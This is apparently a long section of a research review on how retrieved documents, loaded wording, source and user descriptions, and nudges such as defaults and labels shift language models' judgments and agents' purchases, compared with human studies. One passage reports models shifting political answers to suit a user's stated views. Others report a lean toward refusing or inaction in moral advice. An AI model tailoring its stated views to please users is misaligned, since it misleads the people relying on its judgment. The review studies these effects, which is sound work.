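### Three copies of one story

When an assistant searches for a news claim, it may find three pages that all reprint the same agency report. Three independent reports should increase its confidence considerably, but three copies should count about as much as one. A reprint may add a little evidence if the outlet's editors checked the story.

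*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) tests whether models make this distinction. The table gives the percentage of claims that three of its judges accepted.

| What the judge read | Llama 3.2 | phi4 | Gemini Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three copies from one outlet | 0% | 62% | 61% |
| Three copies from three outlets | 71% | 90% | 76% |
| Three copies, with a false note that they are independent | 75% | 84% | 69% |
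| Three copies, with a note that they have one source | 74% | 82% | 0% |
| Three copies, with a table of outlets and original sources | 42% | 88% | 1% |
| Three different wordings, with a note that they rewrite one story | 57% | 99% | 36% |

The first row tests repetition most cleanly, because the copies add neither new words nor new outlets. Phi4 accepted 21% of claims after a single report and 62% after three identical copies, though the extra copies gave it no reason to accept more. Gemini Pro went from 64% to 61%, which is about right. Llama 3.2 accepted none of the claims when all the copies came from one outlet, but 71% when they carried the names of three outlets.

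Telling Llama and phi4 in a note that the copies had one source made little difference. Gemini Pro overcorrected. Its acceptance rate should have returned to about 64%, the rate for one report, but it rejected every claim, including true ones about invented people. It apparently treated the note as a warning that the story was unreliable.

Rewriting also makes duplicates harder to recognise. Gemini accepted every claim when the three reports were worded differently and came with no note about their source. When a note identified them as rewrites of one story, Gemini accepted 36% of the claims and phi4 accepted 99%.

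Duplicates have much less influence when a model only has to find an answer. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026) gave models of different sizes between one and five copies of a document. Extra copies barely changed how often the models answered correctly. The exceptions were a gain of under four percentage points for the smallest model at two or three copies and a similar loss for another model at five. Paraphrased copies didn't help much either. A second copy adds little if the model can already find the answer in the first, but copies can look like confirmation when the model must decide whether to believe the document.

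### The experiment nobody seems to have run

No published experiment appears to have tested whether a model rates a neutral item more highly because the item appeared in retrieved text. The closest is *Reading Too Much into Context* (Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu, 2026), which asked five open-weight models to choose the cheapest product that met a list of requirements, after showing them a review of one product's packaging, appearance or some other feature that wasn't on the list.

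Praise for the wrong product made the models 19 percentage points more likely to choose it, and criticism made them 17 points more likely. Simply mentioning the product therefore mattered far more than what the review said about it. Reviews of the right product didn't increase its share, but the models already chose it about nine times in ten, so its share couldn't rise much.

This resembles the mere exposure effect, but each review contained information about the product, and the study didn't vary the number of mentions. The models may also have treated the presence of a review as a sign that the product was worth considering.

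In the same study, passages about unrelated everyday activities made all five models more likely to accept false claims about wind energy. In an experiment that compared repeated statements with an empty context, this effect could be mistaken for an effect of repetition. Bouleimen and colleagues avoided the problem by having the models rate new and repeated statements after the same feed.

A direct test could follow Zajonc's design. An experimenter would invent 12 company names and have a search tool return pages about a trade fair that mention them only in neutral lists, such as a table of stand numbers. Two names would never appear, and the others would appear 1, 2, 5, 10 or 25 times, with other text between the mentions. Each name would be tested at every frequency across sessions. The model would then rate how appealing it finds just one name per session.

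Several additions would make the result easier to interpret:

- Ratings of each company's size and importance would help separate liking from a general rise. A company with 25 stands is presumably large, so those ratings should go up.
- In some sessions, the instructions would say that software had chosen the number of mentions at random. The model would then have no good reason to prefer the frequent names.
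- Keeping one name at nine mentions while its rivals had either three or 81 would test whether relative exposure matters, as it does in people.
- A choice between two suppliers with identical prices and terms would show whether a higher rating affects what an agent buys.

Experiments could also usefully go well beyond 25 mentions. People's liking often falls after many exposures, but *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) describes earlier work in which a language model gave a sentence steadily higher probability the more often it appeared in the context. If a model's ratings simply followed that probability, they should keep rising at 50 or 100 mentions, by which point a person's liking for the name would probably have fallen.

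## Do the documents a model reads change its moral and political judgments?

Pages about abortion, immigration or gun control usually take a side, and an assistant may read several of them before a user asks for its view. In experiments, reading such pages often shifts models' moral and political answers, mostly toward the side the text takes. It is harder to tell whether the answers shift because the text gives the model good reasons, changes how the issue looks, or sets a voice that the model continues.

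### Reading up to 80,000 words of politics

The most direct test is from Geng and colleagues in November 2025. A model took a side on 51 political survey questions, such as whether to ban single-use plastics, then read documents and answered the questions again with the documents still in its context.

The reading covered 14 political and historical figures and their publications, half leaning conservative and half progressive. The texts included *The Conservative Mind* and *Development as Freedom*. In the reading condition, the researchers put up to 80,000 words of the text into the context. In the research condition, a search agent looked for material on the topic and built up its own notes.

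The table shows the percentage of answers that switched sides, counting each tool choice by the political position it implied.

| Model | Stance, after reading | Stance, after research | Tool choice, after reading | Tool choice, after research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 27.2 | 10.8 | 23.3 | 24.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.4 | 10.6 | 17.8 | 14.9 |
| GPT-5 | 13.5 | 1.7 | 10.1 | 9.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.0 | 9.5 | 25.6 | 23.6 |
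| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.2 | 10.1 | 9.1 | 8.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 6.7 | 5.3 | 15.6 | 10.8 |

All six models' stances moved toward the politics of the text they had read. Conservative texts shifted them more than progressive ones did, probably because the models mostly started on the progressive side and had more room to move the other way.

Longer reading sometimes produced a larger shift. With two conservative texts, the shift kept growing as Geng and colleagues increased the length from 5,000 to 20,000 and then 80,000 tokens, but with two progressive texts it appeared early or not at all. They had chosen these four texts because they produced visible shifts, so the pattern may not hold for the other ten.

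Research moved stances about half as much as reading did, with an average of 8% across the six models compared with 15%. Geng and colleagues explain that research agents tend to take short excerpts and write brief summaries instead of keeping whole documents, partly for copyright reasons. An agent also chooses its own sources, and its selection may not be balanced. *Media Source Matters More Than Content* (Dai, Cao and colleagues) found that models consistently tend to cite left-leaning news outlets.

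Changes in tool choice matched changes in stance only loosely, though Geng and colleagues say the two align. After research, GPT-5 switched its stance on 1.7% of questions and its tool choice on 9.9%. On average, tool choices changed almost as often after research (15%) as after reading (17%), even though the effect on stances was half as large after research. Some of those changes may be ordinary variation between runs, which isn't subtracted in the table. Even equal percentages wouldn't show that a model changed its stance and its tool choice on the same questions.

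The same researchers had models argue with each other about moral dilemmas and safety questions. GPT-5 switched sides on 54.7% of questions after ten rounds of debate, far more than after any reading. But the researchers used different questions for the debates, and had chosen the safety questions because the two models disagreed about them, so the gap between 54.7% and 13.5% doesn't show how much more debate changes a model's judgments than reading does.

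### Hiding the sentences about the topic

A conservative book might change a model's answer on gun control because it contains an argument about guns. To test this, Geng and colleagues used a text-embedding model, which turns sentences into lists of numbers so that software can compare their meanings. For each of ten survey topics, they found the 10, 50, 100 or 200 sentences in a text closest in meaning to the topic. They then gave the model either the text with those sentences blacked out or only those sentences. They used six texts and two models, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-V3.1.

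Blacking out the sentences did not consistently reduce the shift. With conservative texts, Grok 4 switched sides in 87% of cases when ten sentences were blacked out and in 90% when 200 were. (These rates are far above the 27% in the main experiment, presumably because of the texts and topics selected.) Geng and colleagues infer that the shifts come mainly from the broad framing that builds up over the whole text, not from information about the topic.

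Their own figures only partly support this. When Grok 4 read only the ten closest sentences from a conservative text, it switched in 77% of cases, rising to 90% with 50 sentences. So either the sentences about the topic or the rest of the book could produce most of the switches on its own.

The test is also small. Three texts and ten topics give 30 combinations, so one changed answer moves a percentage by more than three points. DeepSeek-V3.1 changed its answer so rarely that its results depend on only a few cases.

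Similarity is also a poor measure of relevance, as the researchers acknowledge. A chapter on why the state should leave families alone is relevant to both abortion and gun control, even if it mentions neither. If sentences average 20 words, an 80,000-word book has about 4,000 sentences, and hiding 200 leaves 95% of the text in place.

### Reasons, framing or playing along

A text could produce these shifts in at least three ways. It could persuade by giving reasons, such as evidence that a policy failed. It could frame the issue by making one side of it prominent, without adding a reason. Or it could lead the model to answer as the text's author, or the person who supplied the text, would be expected to answer. A model that has just read 80,000 words of conservative prose might continue in the same voice.

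Playing along would also survive the blacking-out test, because the author's politics are plain from the other 95% of the book. Other changes to an experiment would separate the three explanations better:

| Change to the experiment | If reasons moved the answer | If framing did | If the model is playing along |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the arguments with poor ones for the same side | Smaller shift | Similar shift | Similar shift |
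| Restate the arguments in a neutral summary | Similar shift | Smaller shift | Smaller shift |
| Keep the text but change its stated author | Little change | Little change | Shift follows the author |
| Ask about an issue the text has no bearing on | Little or no shift | Little or no shift | Shift toward the author's likely view |

The predictions are only rough. For example, a different author can be a good reason to trust a factual claim more or less. Several of these effects can also occur together. *Disentangling interaction and bias effects in opinion dynamics of large language models* (Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann, 2026) handles this in dialogues between models by estimating three biases at once: toward the model's usual stance, toward agreeing with whatever statement the prompt contains, and toward the stance of the agent that spoke first.

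### Do arguments persuade models more than they persuade people?

In *Echoes of Agreement*, Kaur (2025) gave four older models the 62 statements of the Political Compass test, a popular online quiz. The models rated each statement from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), first alone and then with a short argument for or against it, written by GPT-4.

Mistral's average rating was −0.28 without an argument, 0.79 with a supporting one and −0.58 with an opposing one. Cohere's Command R shifted similarly. The other two models responded less consistently. Supporting arguments barely changed DeepSeek-R1's average (0.39 to 0.35), while opposing ones lowered it to −0.53. Llama 3.2's average rose from −0.31 to 0.07 when an opposing argument came in the same prompt as the statement, but fell when the argument came after the model's first answer.

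Kaur also used arguments that people had rated for quality, and found that an argument's strength affected how often models moved in its direction. This is some evidence that reasons matter. But the prompt asked for the "correct opinion", which may have led the models to treat the argument as a hint about the expected answer.

Geng and colleagues' conversations allow a similar check, because the researchers assigned the persuading model a technique. If models switch mainly because of the reasons they are given, relevant facts should persuade them more often than endorsements by high-status people. GPT-5 switched 72.7% of the time with facts and 64.4% with endorsements, and Claude Sonnet 4 switched 27.2% and 15.1% of the time. For GPT-OSS-120B both figures were 24.4%, and for DeepSeek-V3.1 endorsements worked slightly better.

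Political persuasion usually has small effects on people. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) combined 59 experiments on campaign advertisements and found that an advertisement moved candidate ratings by an average of about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. Longer arguments on a single policy have larger effects. In an experiment by Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018), newspaper opinion pieces moved readers' views by about half a point on a seven-point scale, and the effect lasted at least a month.

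Half a point is 8% of the length of that scale, while Mistral's move of 1.07 points after a supporting argument is 27% of Kaur's. The comparison is crude because the questions and arguments differed, but it suggests that some older models were considerably easier to move than newspaper readers. The opinion pieces also had hardly any effect on issues they didn't discuss, so readers seem to have responded to the particular argument without adopting the author's politics as a whole. The blacking-out test doesn't show whether Grok 4 adopted an author's politics as a whole.

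Many stances don't change at all. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) covers nine models and 24 political issues, with prompts that included opposing arguments and translations into other languages, and reports no change of stance in 118 of the 216 combinations of model and issue. Models in Kaur's study also kept the same stance on some statements, such as one about the superiority of the reader's own race.

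### Loaded words

In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) wrote pairs of questions that asked for an opinion on the same policy in different terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". The pairs covered ten political topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. The researchers tested seven open-weight models and three closed ones, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, so this is one of the few studies of value judgments with models from late 2026.

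Changing the terms moved the average answer by 0.74 points on a five-point scale, always toward the side that uses those terms. The open-weight models switched sides in 16.9% of pairs and the closed models in 4.2%. Among the closed models, GPT-6 Luna switched sides in 20.9% of pairs on multiple-choice questions, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in less than 1%.

Terms had the largest effect on questions about Gaza and gun control, at more than a point each, and the smallest on immigration, at 0.28 points. Models may have seen the dispute over "illegal immigrants" so often in training that they no longer infer much from the term about which answer is expected, though the study didn't test this.

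Political premises had an average effect of 1.14 points, which was larger than the effect of terms. For example, one version of a question about immigration policy might first mention pressure on public services, while another might first mention economic growth. These premises are partly reasons, because pressure on services is relevant to the policy. The multiple-choice version also presented the two sides as separate statements, so a model could agree with both without contradicting itself.

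Even the loaded terms don't completely isolate the effect of framing. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues point out that contested words carry their own assumptions. Such words also reveal information about the speaker, as gain and loss wording does. The terms appeared in the user's question, so the study doesn't show how strongly they would affect a model's judgments if they were in a retrieved page.

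### The form of the question

An experimenter has to know how much a model's verdict depends on the wording of the question before attributing a changed verdict to a document. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, gave models and people moral dilemmas with opposite wordings, such as whether to do something or whether to refrain from it. Most of the models leaned toward answering "no" to both wordings, so their advice reversed when the wording did.

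404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that changing the wording of everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit shifted people's answers by 4.6 percentage points and the four models' answers by 9.8 to 33.7 points. The models also favoured inaction more strongly than people did. The models chose the option that helped others 99% of the time when it required no action, but about half the time when it required action. People chose it about half the time in both cases.

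The biases probably come from instruction tuning. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, reports that the chatbot version of Llama 3.1 showed both biases, while the version without instruction tuning and Centaur, a model trained on psychology experiments, did not.

People's moral judgments can shift too. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) found that the order in which people read a set of dilemmas changed their verdicts, and that professional philosophers were as susceptible as non-philosophers.

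A lean toward "no" could reflect a preference for the word itself, for its place in the list of options, or for rejecting whatever the question proposes. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated these by independently varying the wording, order and labels across ten models and 1.35 million trials. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a bias of 0.91 toward "no", on a scale where 1 is the strongest possible. Of this, 0.70 came from the word and 0.21 from its position. With neutral labels such as A and B, the model had no detectable preference for rejecting.

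When neutral labels replaced "yes" and "no", GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning had a pull of 0.42 toward affirming whatever the question proposed. The usual test, which uses those words, found a pull of only 0.08. It can miss this bias because a preference for the word "no" can cancel a preference for affirming.

A constant lean toward one option doesn't explain Geng and colleagues' results, because they asked the same question before and after the reading, so the lean would cancel out. But if reading 80,000 words also changed how strongly a model leaned, that would look like a change of opinion. One way around this is Huang's method, in which the model states its decision in free text and a second model records which side it took. The decisions recorded this way correlated well (a median of 0.87) with the models' graded ratings of the same dilemmas.

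### Relevant circumstances and irrelevant smells

Some details should change a moral verdict. Many people would break a rule for their own child but not for a stranger. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, added details of this kind to 302 dilemmas, such as whether to kill a gang leader to free hostages. One variation spelled out the good that breaking the rule would do, another described the victims' suffering vividly, and a third replaced strangers with friends or family.

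Nearly all of the 22 models became more willing to break the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. People shifted by similar amounts. In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, the shifts were 12 points for personal relationships, 11 for vivid suffering and 8 for spelled-out benefits. However, models on average reacted most to benefits, which moved people least. Models that agreed with people on the original dilemmas didn't necessarily shift as people did.

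This sensitivity is a bias only if the detail is irrelevant, and moral philosophers disagree about which details are relevant. A family tie may create a real obligation. Hostages are presumably terrified anyway, so a description of their terrified screams adds almost no information and is closer to pure framing.

In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) placed a short story about something pleasant, neutral or unpleasant, such as a picnic or a foul smell, before an unrelated moral question. After unpleasant stories, models more often chose to break moral rules themselves and more often judged other people's behaviour wrong.

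The largest effect was a drop of more than 30 percentage points in the probability of choosing the moral action in clear-cut cases, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run. This was in one small model, Llama-3.2-3B, compared with giving it no story. Every kind of story lowered that model's score, even pleasant ones, so much of the drop came from having extra text. Compared with neutral stories, unpleasant ones lowered the probability by a little over 10 points at most. GPT-4.1, the only large model in the study, showed no significant effect on two of the three sets of questions. Unpleasant pictures changed the scores of the two models tested with them by less than two points.

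One possible cause is that Qwen3-4B was predicting how a character would act instead of judging how one should. The stories were in the second person, and the word "Later" connected them to the dilemma. After a story about a dirty roommate, the model wrote in its reasoning that "maybe the user is in a bad mood" and considered what such a person would be likely to do. Shaw and colleagues suggest that training texts often use bad experiences to excuse bad behaviour.

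Shaw and colleagues compare their results with experiments in which people were more helpful when they could smell cinnamon rolls and less helpful near a noisy lawnmower. But the evidence that such cues affect people's moral judgments is weak. Landy and Goodwin (2015) combined 50 studies of incidental disgust, such as a bad smell in the room, and found that it made moral judgments harsher by only 0.11 standard deviations. After they corrected for publication bias, the effect disappeared. Small models may therefore be more sensitive to a description of a foul smell than people are to a real one.

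### Who wrote it, and who is asking

A model that judges an argument only by its reasons should rate it similarly whoever made it. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models write 4,800 short statements on 24 controversial topics. The models then rated their agreement with each statement under ten descriptions of its author, producing 192,000 ratings.

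When no author was given, average agreement was nearly always above 90%, whichever model had written the statement. Attributing the statements to "a person from China" lowered agreement in all four models. The largest overall drop was about 6 points, in DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model. On international politics, DeepSeek's agreement fell by 24 points and Grok 2's by 14, but o3-mini's fell by less than 3.

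In one case, DeepSeek gave a statement supporting Taiwan's independence a score of 85% when it was attributed to "a person" and 0% when attributed to "a person from China". Its reasoning was that a Chinese person should be expected to support the One-China Principle. The score seems to reflect whether the view suited the supposed author rather than whether the argument was good. On the war in Gaza, DeepSeek's agreement was about one point higher for supposedly Chinese authors, so a Chinese attribution doesn't always lower the score.

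A model's answers can also depend on who is asking. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues kept their survey questions fixed and added a short biography of the user. Describing the user as liberal instead of conservative moved the answers by between 0.61 points (Claude Haiku 5.5) and 1.48 points (Qwen 3.6 27B) on the five-point scale. Race, gender, age and education had much smaller effects. Because only the biography changed and it contained no arguments, this is the clearest evidence in any of these studies of models adjusting their answers to suit the user. An agent that has read a user's emails may well have the same information.

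People also respond to a source's supposed politics, but often by resisting the source. In a survey experiment, 2,144 Americans talked with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports that briefly warning participants that the chatbot was biased against their party reduced its persuasive effect by 28%, and that those who saw the warning argued back more.

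### Stereotypes from a document collection

Some questions about social groups have a correct answer, unlike most value judgments. Suppose a man and a woman arrive late for a board meeting, and somebody asks which of them was the secretary. The story doesn't identify the secretary, so the right answer is "unknown".

Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala (2025), in *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases*, asked 16 models questions like this after a search step retrieved ten sentences from a collection. One collection contained stereotypes, such as a claim that women can't drive, and another contained the reverse, such as the same claim about men. They scored bias as the percentage of stereotyped answers minus the percentage of answers that went against the stereotype.

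On gender questions with no stated answer, the stereotyped collection raised every model's bias score. GPT-3.5's score rose from 5 to 15, o4-mini's from 2 to 10, and the largest Qwen chat model's from about 0 to 12. Documents could therefore introduce bias in a model that showed almost none by itself. The reversed collection usually lowered the score, though o4-mini's rose slightly, from 2 to 5.

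The stereotypes don't justify these shifts, because even a true generalisation about women wouldn't show who took the notes at one particular meeting. The models may again have given the kind of answer the user seemed to want, with the ten stereotyped sentences as the cue. Real searches seldom return ten bare stereotypes in a row, so ordinary web pages probably have a smaller effect.

Longer documents can also pass on their slant to a model's answers. *How Temperature Shapes Ideological Discourse in Retrieval-Augmented Generation?* (2026) identifies three ideological positions in 1,117 articles about COVID-19 treatments and measures how closely models' answers resemble them after retrieval. The resemblance depended on sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses each word. It was strongest at moderate temperatures and weaker at low ones. Tests run only at the lowest temperature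 could therefore underestimate how much slant a system passes on.

Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala also asked their questions with an added sentence that gave the answer, such as one saying that the man had been responsible for the notes. The retrieved stereotypes then had much less influence on average, but the bias score of Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model still rose from about 0 to 14.

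## Do defaults, labels and suggestions steer agents more than they steer people?

A user can ignore a model's poor opinion, but an agent that buys the wrong kettle has already spent the user's money. A model's opinions also only partly predict its actions. After models read political texts, their stated stances only loosely matched their tool choices. Researchers have therefore tested agents directly, using the defaults, labels and suggestions that shops and governments use on people. Many agents follow these cues more often than people do, though some of the cues are worth following.

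### How far nudges move people

A nudge is a small change in how options are presented that predictably shifts people's choices without removing any option or greatly changing the incentives. One example is a default, the option people get if they do nothing, such as a pension contribution that their employer has set at 5%.

Defaults seem to be among the strongest nudges. *Framing the Default* cites a meta-analysis with an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations. Making an option the default would, with an effect that size, raise the share of people choosing it from 50% to about 77%. Results varied widely, and two studies found that a default made people less likely to choose the option. Defaults worked better when people took them as a sign of what the designer recommended.

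The evidence on nudges in general is weaker. Mertens and colleagues (2022) combined 447 results and found an average effect of 0.43. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reduced this to 0.04. For the category that includes defaults, the estimate fell from 0.58 to 0.12, with an interval from 0 to 0.43, so the evidence for that category is inconclusive. A second reply, *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, 2022), put the overall average at about zero.

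Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) objects that an average near zero can hide many real effects. Both corrections assume that the true effects follow a bell curve, so they imply many unpublished negative results, although 91% of the published estimates are positive. In Maier and colleagues' own model, nudges that work in the intended direction have an average effect of 0.26. But the positive half of any spread around zero has a positive average, and a designer doesn't know in advance which half a new nudge will fall into.

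Trials by government nudge units largely avoid publication bias because researchers could get records of every trial. According to *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research*, 126 such trials with 23 million people raised take-up by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points for nudge trials published in academic journals.

A typical human effect could therefore be anywhere from one or two points to more than 20, depending on the nudge and the setting. To find out whether agents are easier to steer than people, experimenters need to give both the same task.

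### Paying to look inside the baskets

*LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025) used a game that people had played in an earlier study. A player chooses one of several baskets, which hold different numbers of each prize. The player knows what each prize is worth but has to spend points, usually 2, to see how many of one prize a basket holds. Random choices earn about 150 points and the best possible play earns about 184.

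The researchers converted the game to text and gave it to eight models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o3-mini. In some rounds they offered a default basket, suggested a basket, or highlighted one prize by making it cheaper to look up.

| Nudge | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Default basket | Chose it 88% of the time (51% without the nudge) | 89% to 100% |
| Basket suggested at the start | Chose it 37% of the time | 62% to 99% |
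| Extra basket suggested after a choice | Switched 34% of the time | Five models switched more often, one about as often, and two less often (13% and 15%) |
| Cheaper to look up one prize | Looked there first 81% of the time (58% without the nudge) | Three models did so more often, most of the others less often |

An early suggestion clearly steered the models more than it steered people, but the other results are mixed. People responded to the default far more than the government trials would lead us to expect, so the game probably exaggerates the effect of nudges on both people and models.

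Following the default was a good strategy because it was always the basket with the most prizes in total, though not always the most valuable one. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o3-mini and Claude 3 Haiku all earned exactly 179.5 points on average in these rounds, which is what they would have earned by accepting every default. People earned 174.9. Accepting a reasonable default makes sense for an agent that plays badly without one. GPT-4o mini earned only 143 points without the default, less than it would have by choosing at random, mainly because it spent too many points revealing information.

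The early suggestions were much less helpful. The researchers picked a basket at random and revealed its largest count for free, with a message such as "Consider basket 6 - it has 8 A prizes!" A sensible player would use the free information and still check other baskets. People earned about as much with the suggestion as without it. GPT-4o earned 171 points without a suggestion, but no model earned more than 159 with one, so GPT-4o lost more than half its advantage over random play when it received the suggestion.

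A lower price for information is a real incentive only if the information matters. A prize worth 1 point deserves little attention when another is worth 16. People were less likely to look at the prize with the cheaper information when it was a poor place to start. In those cases, every model looked at it more often than people did.

Asking the models to reason step by step had little effect on how much information most of them bought. Giving them twelve worked examples from human players made some models, including GPT-4o, search in a more humanlike way. Neither method removed the models' sensitivity to nudges. With the examples, Gemini 1.5 Pro began accepting defaults at the beginning of a round, which it had never done before.

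### Two products in two browser tabs

A shopping agent faces more cues at once. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) showed 17 models the pages for two similar products in a simulated online shop and told them to add the better one to the cart. The products' ratings differed by no more than 10 points out of 100, and the more expensive one cost at most 50% more. In some runs, software inserted a line below one product's title, such as "This product is a best seller!" The researchers then repeated the experiment with equal ratings, and again with equal ratings and prices.

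Thirty people also made 50 choices each between the original products. The table shows how many percentage points each cue added to a product's chance of being chosen. A negative figure in the last column means the chooser favoured the product it saw second.

| Chooser | Higher rating | Lower price | Inserted line | Inserted line, equal ratings and prices | Seen first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5.0 | 9.4 | 9.9 | Not tested | 4.0 |
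| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.7 | 32.5 | 37.2 | 55.9 | −9.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.8 | 33.8 | 31.2 | 55.8 | −2.0 |
| GPT-4o | 33.8 | 31.9 | 30.7 | 62.1 | −10.0 |
| GPT-5 | 61.8 | 24.5 | 13.4 | 53.3 | 16.7 |
| o3 | 77.6 | 15.2 | 7.7 | 48.4 | 13.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 64.7 | 30.2 | 1.4 | 9.7 | 5.2 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 2.9 | −0.9 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 88.8 |

Ratings influenced nearly all the agents far more than they influenced people. But people saw only the original products, and with those, nine of the 17 models responded less to the inserted lines than people did. The largest effects of the lines, such as GPT-4o's 62 points, come from products with equal ratings and prices, for which there is no human comparison. The human estimates are also imprecise, and of the human effects, only that of the inserted line was statistically distinguishable from zero.

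A bigger shift doesn't necessarily mean that an agent gives a cue more weight. Suppose a "best seller" label on a kettle is worth 50 cents to every shopper. Someone who prefers another kettle by $5 will still buy that one, and the label will sway only shoppers who are almost indifferent. An agent with no taste in kettles is nearly always indifferent, so the same 50 cents can decide its choice every time. This would also explain why the lines had much larger effects once ratings and prices were equal.

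The agents' response to user preferences fits this explanation. In a follow-up with six models, telling the agents "The user doesn't trust recommendations from experts" nearly eliminated the effect of expert endorsements, while telling them that the user highly values such recommendations made them follow the endorsements almost every time. But the stated preference often overrode everything else, so an agent told about a tight budget might choose a much worse product to save a dollar.

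Whether an agent should follow a cue depends on what the cue tells a shopper who knows nothing else:

| Cue | Should an uninformed shopper use it? |
|---|---|
| Lower price | Yes, if the products otherwise look equally good |
| Higher rating | Yes, but a gap of a few points is weak evidence of quality |
| Wirecutter's top pick | Yes, if it's true, and an agent with a search tool could check |
| Best seller, or 50,000 customers | A little, because popular products are less likely to be terrible, but the seller may be exaggerating |
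| Buy one, get one free | Yes, if the user wants two |
| Newer version available, or no returns | Yes, as reasons for caution |
| Limited edition, or available only for the next hour | No, because neither says anything about quality |
| Order of the tabs | No |

By this standard, the agents did reasonably well at telling the inserted lines apart. The Wirecutter endorsement had the largest effect, followed by the free second item and the best-seller label. But when ratings and prices were equal, all ten lines shifted the average choice, including the two about scarcity. The Wirecutter endorsements were also invented, and a dishonest seller could invent one just as easily.

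Two of the agents' behaviours are harder to justify. In the matched experiments, 13 of the 17 models were sensitive to the order of the products, and most of these favoured the second one. The agents also responded almost as strongly to small differences in price and rating as to large ones, whereas a sensible shopper would care much more about saving $50 than saving $1.

### Does more reasoning make agents harder to steer?

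*A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that operate a website by clicking and typing. The agents used six models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, each with reasoning off or set to high. They bought groceries for a meal with friends, choosing between two products in each of six categories. One group saw neutral pages, another found one product in each category already selected, and a third saw one product labelled as having the highest customer satisfaction.

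The researchers based their predictions on dual-process theory, which distinguishes fast, automatic thinking from slow, reflective thinking. They predicted that both nudges would work. They also predicted that more reasoning would weaken the default, because defaults work automatically, and strengthen the satisfaction label, because the label works only if an agent thinks about it.

All three predictions held on average. Agents chose the target product about half the time on the neutral pages. The default raised this to 92% without reasoning and 86% with high reasoning, and the satisfaction label raised it to 96% and 98%. Both nudges also worked on people in the experiment that Halimeh and colleagues adapted, but less strongly.

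Models varied widely around these averages. High reasoning cut Gemini 3.5 Flash's acceptance of the default from 84% to 48%, the rate at which it would choose that option with no default. The default had less effect on the flagship models than on the smaller ones, and reasoning weakened that effect mainly in the flagships. Reasoning strengthened the effect of the satisfaction label mainly in smaller models, such as GPT-5.4-mini, whose rate of following the label rose from 91% to 99%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the label every time with or without reasoning, so its rate could not rise.

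The difference between the two nudges may come from how much information each gives about the product, and have little to do with automatic and reflective thinking. Preselecting a carton of milk gives an agent almost no information about the milk, especially when the user has asked the agent to choose the product it prefers, whereas high customer satisfaction is evidence of quality. An agent that thinks more carefully should therefore rely less on the default and more on the label, which is what happened. Halimeh and colleagues describe the increased reliance on the label as greater susceptibility, but an agent with little else to go on was right to use it.

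A clearer test would use a reflective nudge that carries no information about quality, such as a note that the last five shoppers were assigned this product at random. Dual-process theory predicts that reasoning would strengthen the nudge's effect, but if agents use evidence sensibly, reasoning would weaken it. Comparing random defaults with informed advice can show whether an agent also distinguishes defaults that carry information from those that don't.

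The theory is also disputed for people. *Emotion Beyond Bias* reports that people's susceptibility to nudges depends on whether they already wanted the option, not on whether they decide automatically or deliberately. An agent buying groceries for an unfamiliar user has no such preferences to follow unless the user states them, which may be one reason nearly any cue can sway it.

### Keeping the plan already in place

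People often prefer to leave things as they are, which is one reason defaults work. Models can show a similar status quo bias when they give advice, even if nobody has preselected an option. The University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026) describes a test of 11 models with nearly 55,000 prompts about vehicles, recipes, home heating and climate policy. The full study is *Large language models exhibit status quo bias in climate-relevant advice*, in *Environmental Research Communications*.

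When the prompt asked whether to proceed with a plan, the models said yes 70% of the time if the plan was already in place and 34% of the time if it was new. A preference for inaction could explain this gap, since continuing an old plan and rejecting a new one both leave things unchanged. A general tendency to say "no" would lower both figures, so it can't account for the difference.

Some preference for existing plans is sensible, because somebody presumably had a reason to adopt them and cancelling them may waste money already committed to contracts or staff. But these reasons vary from case to case, and a 36-point gap would be hard to justify if the plans had the same merits and switching cost nothing.

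The models also recommended electric cars less often than people in the user's country were already buying them. That alone doesn't prove bias, because a model that always recommends the most common type of car would never recommend an electric one in a country where 20% of buyers choose them. But in Norway, where most new cars are electric, such a model would recommend electric cars more often than people buy them. The models recommended them less often there too, so favoring the most common type can't explain the Norwegian result.

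## Do the human and the model effects have the same causes?

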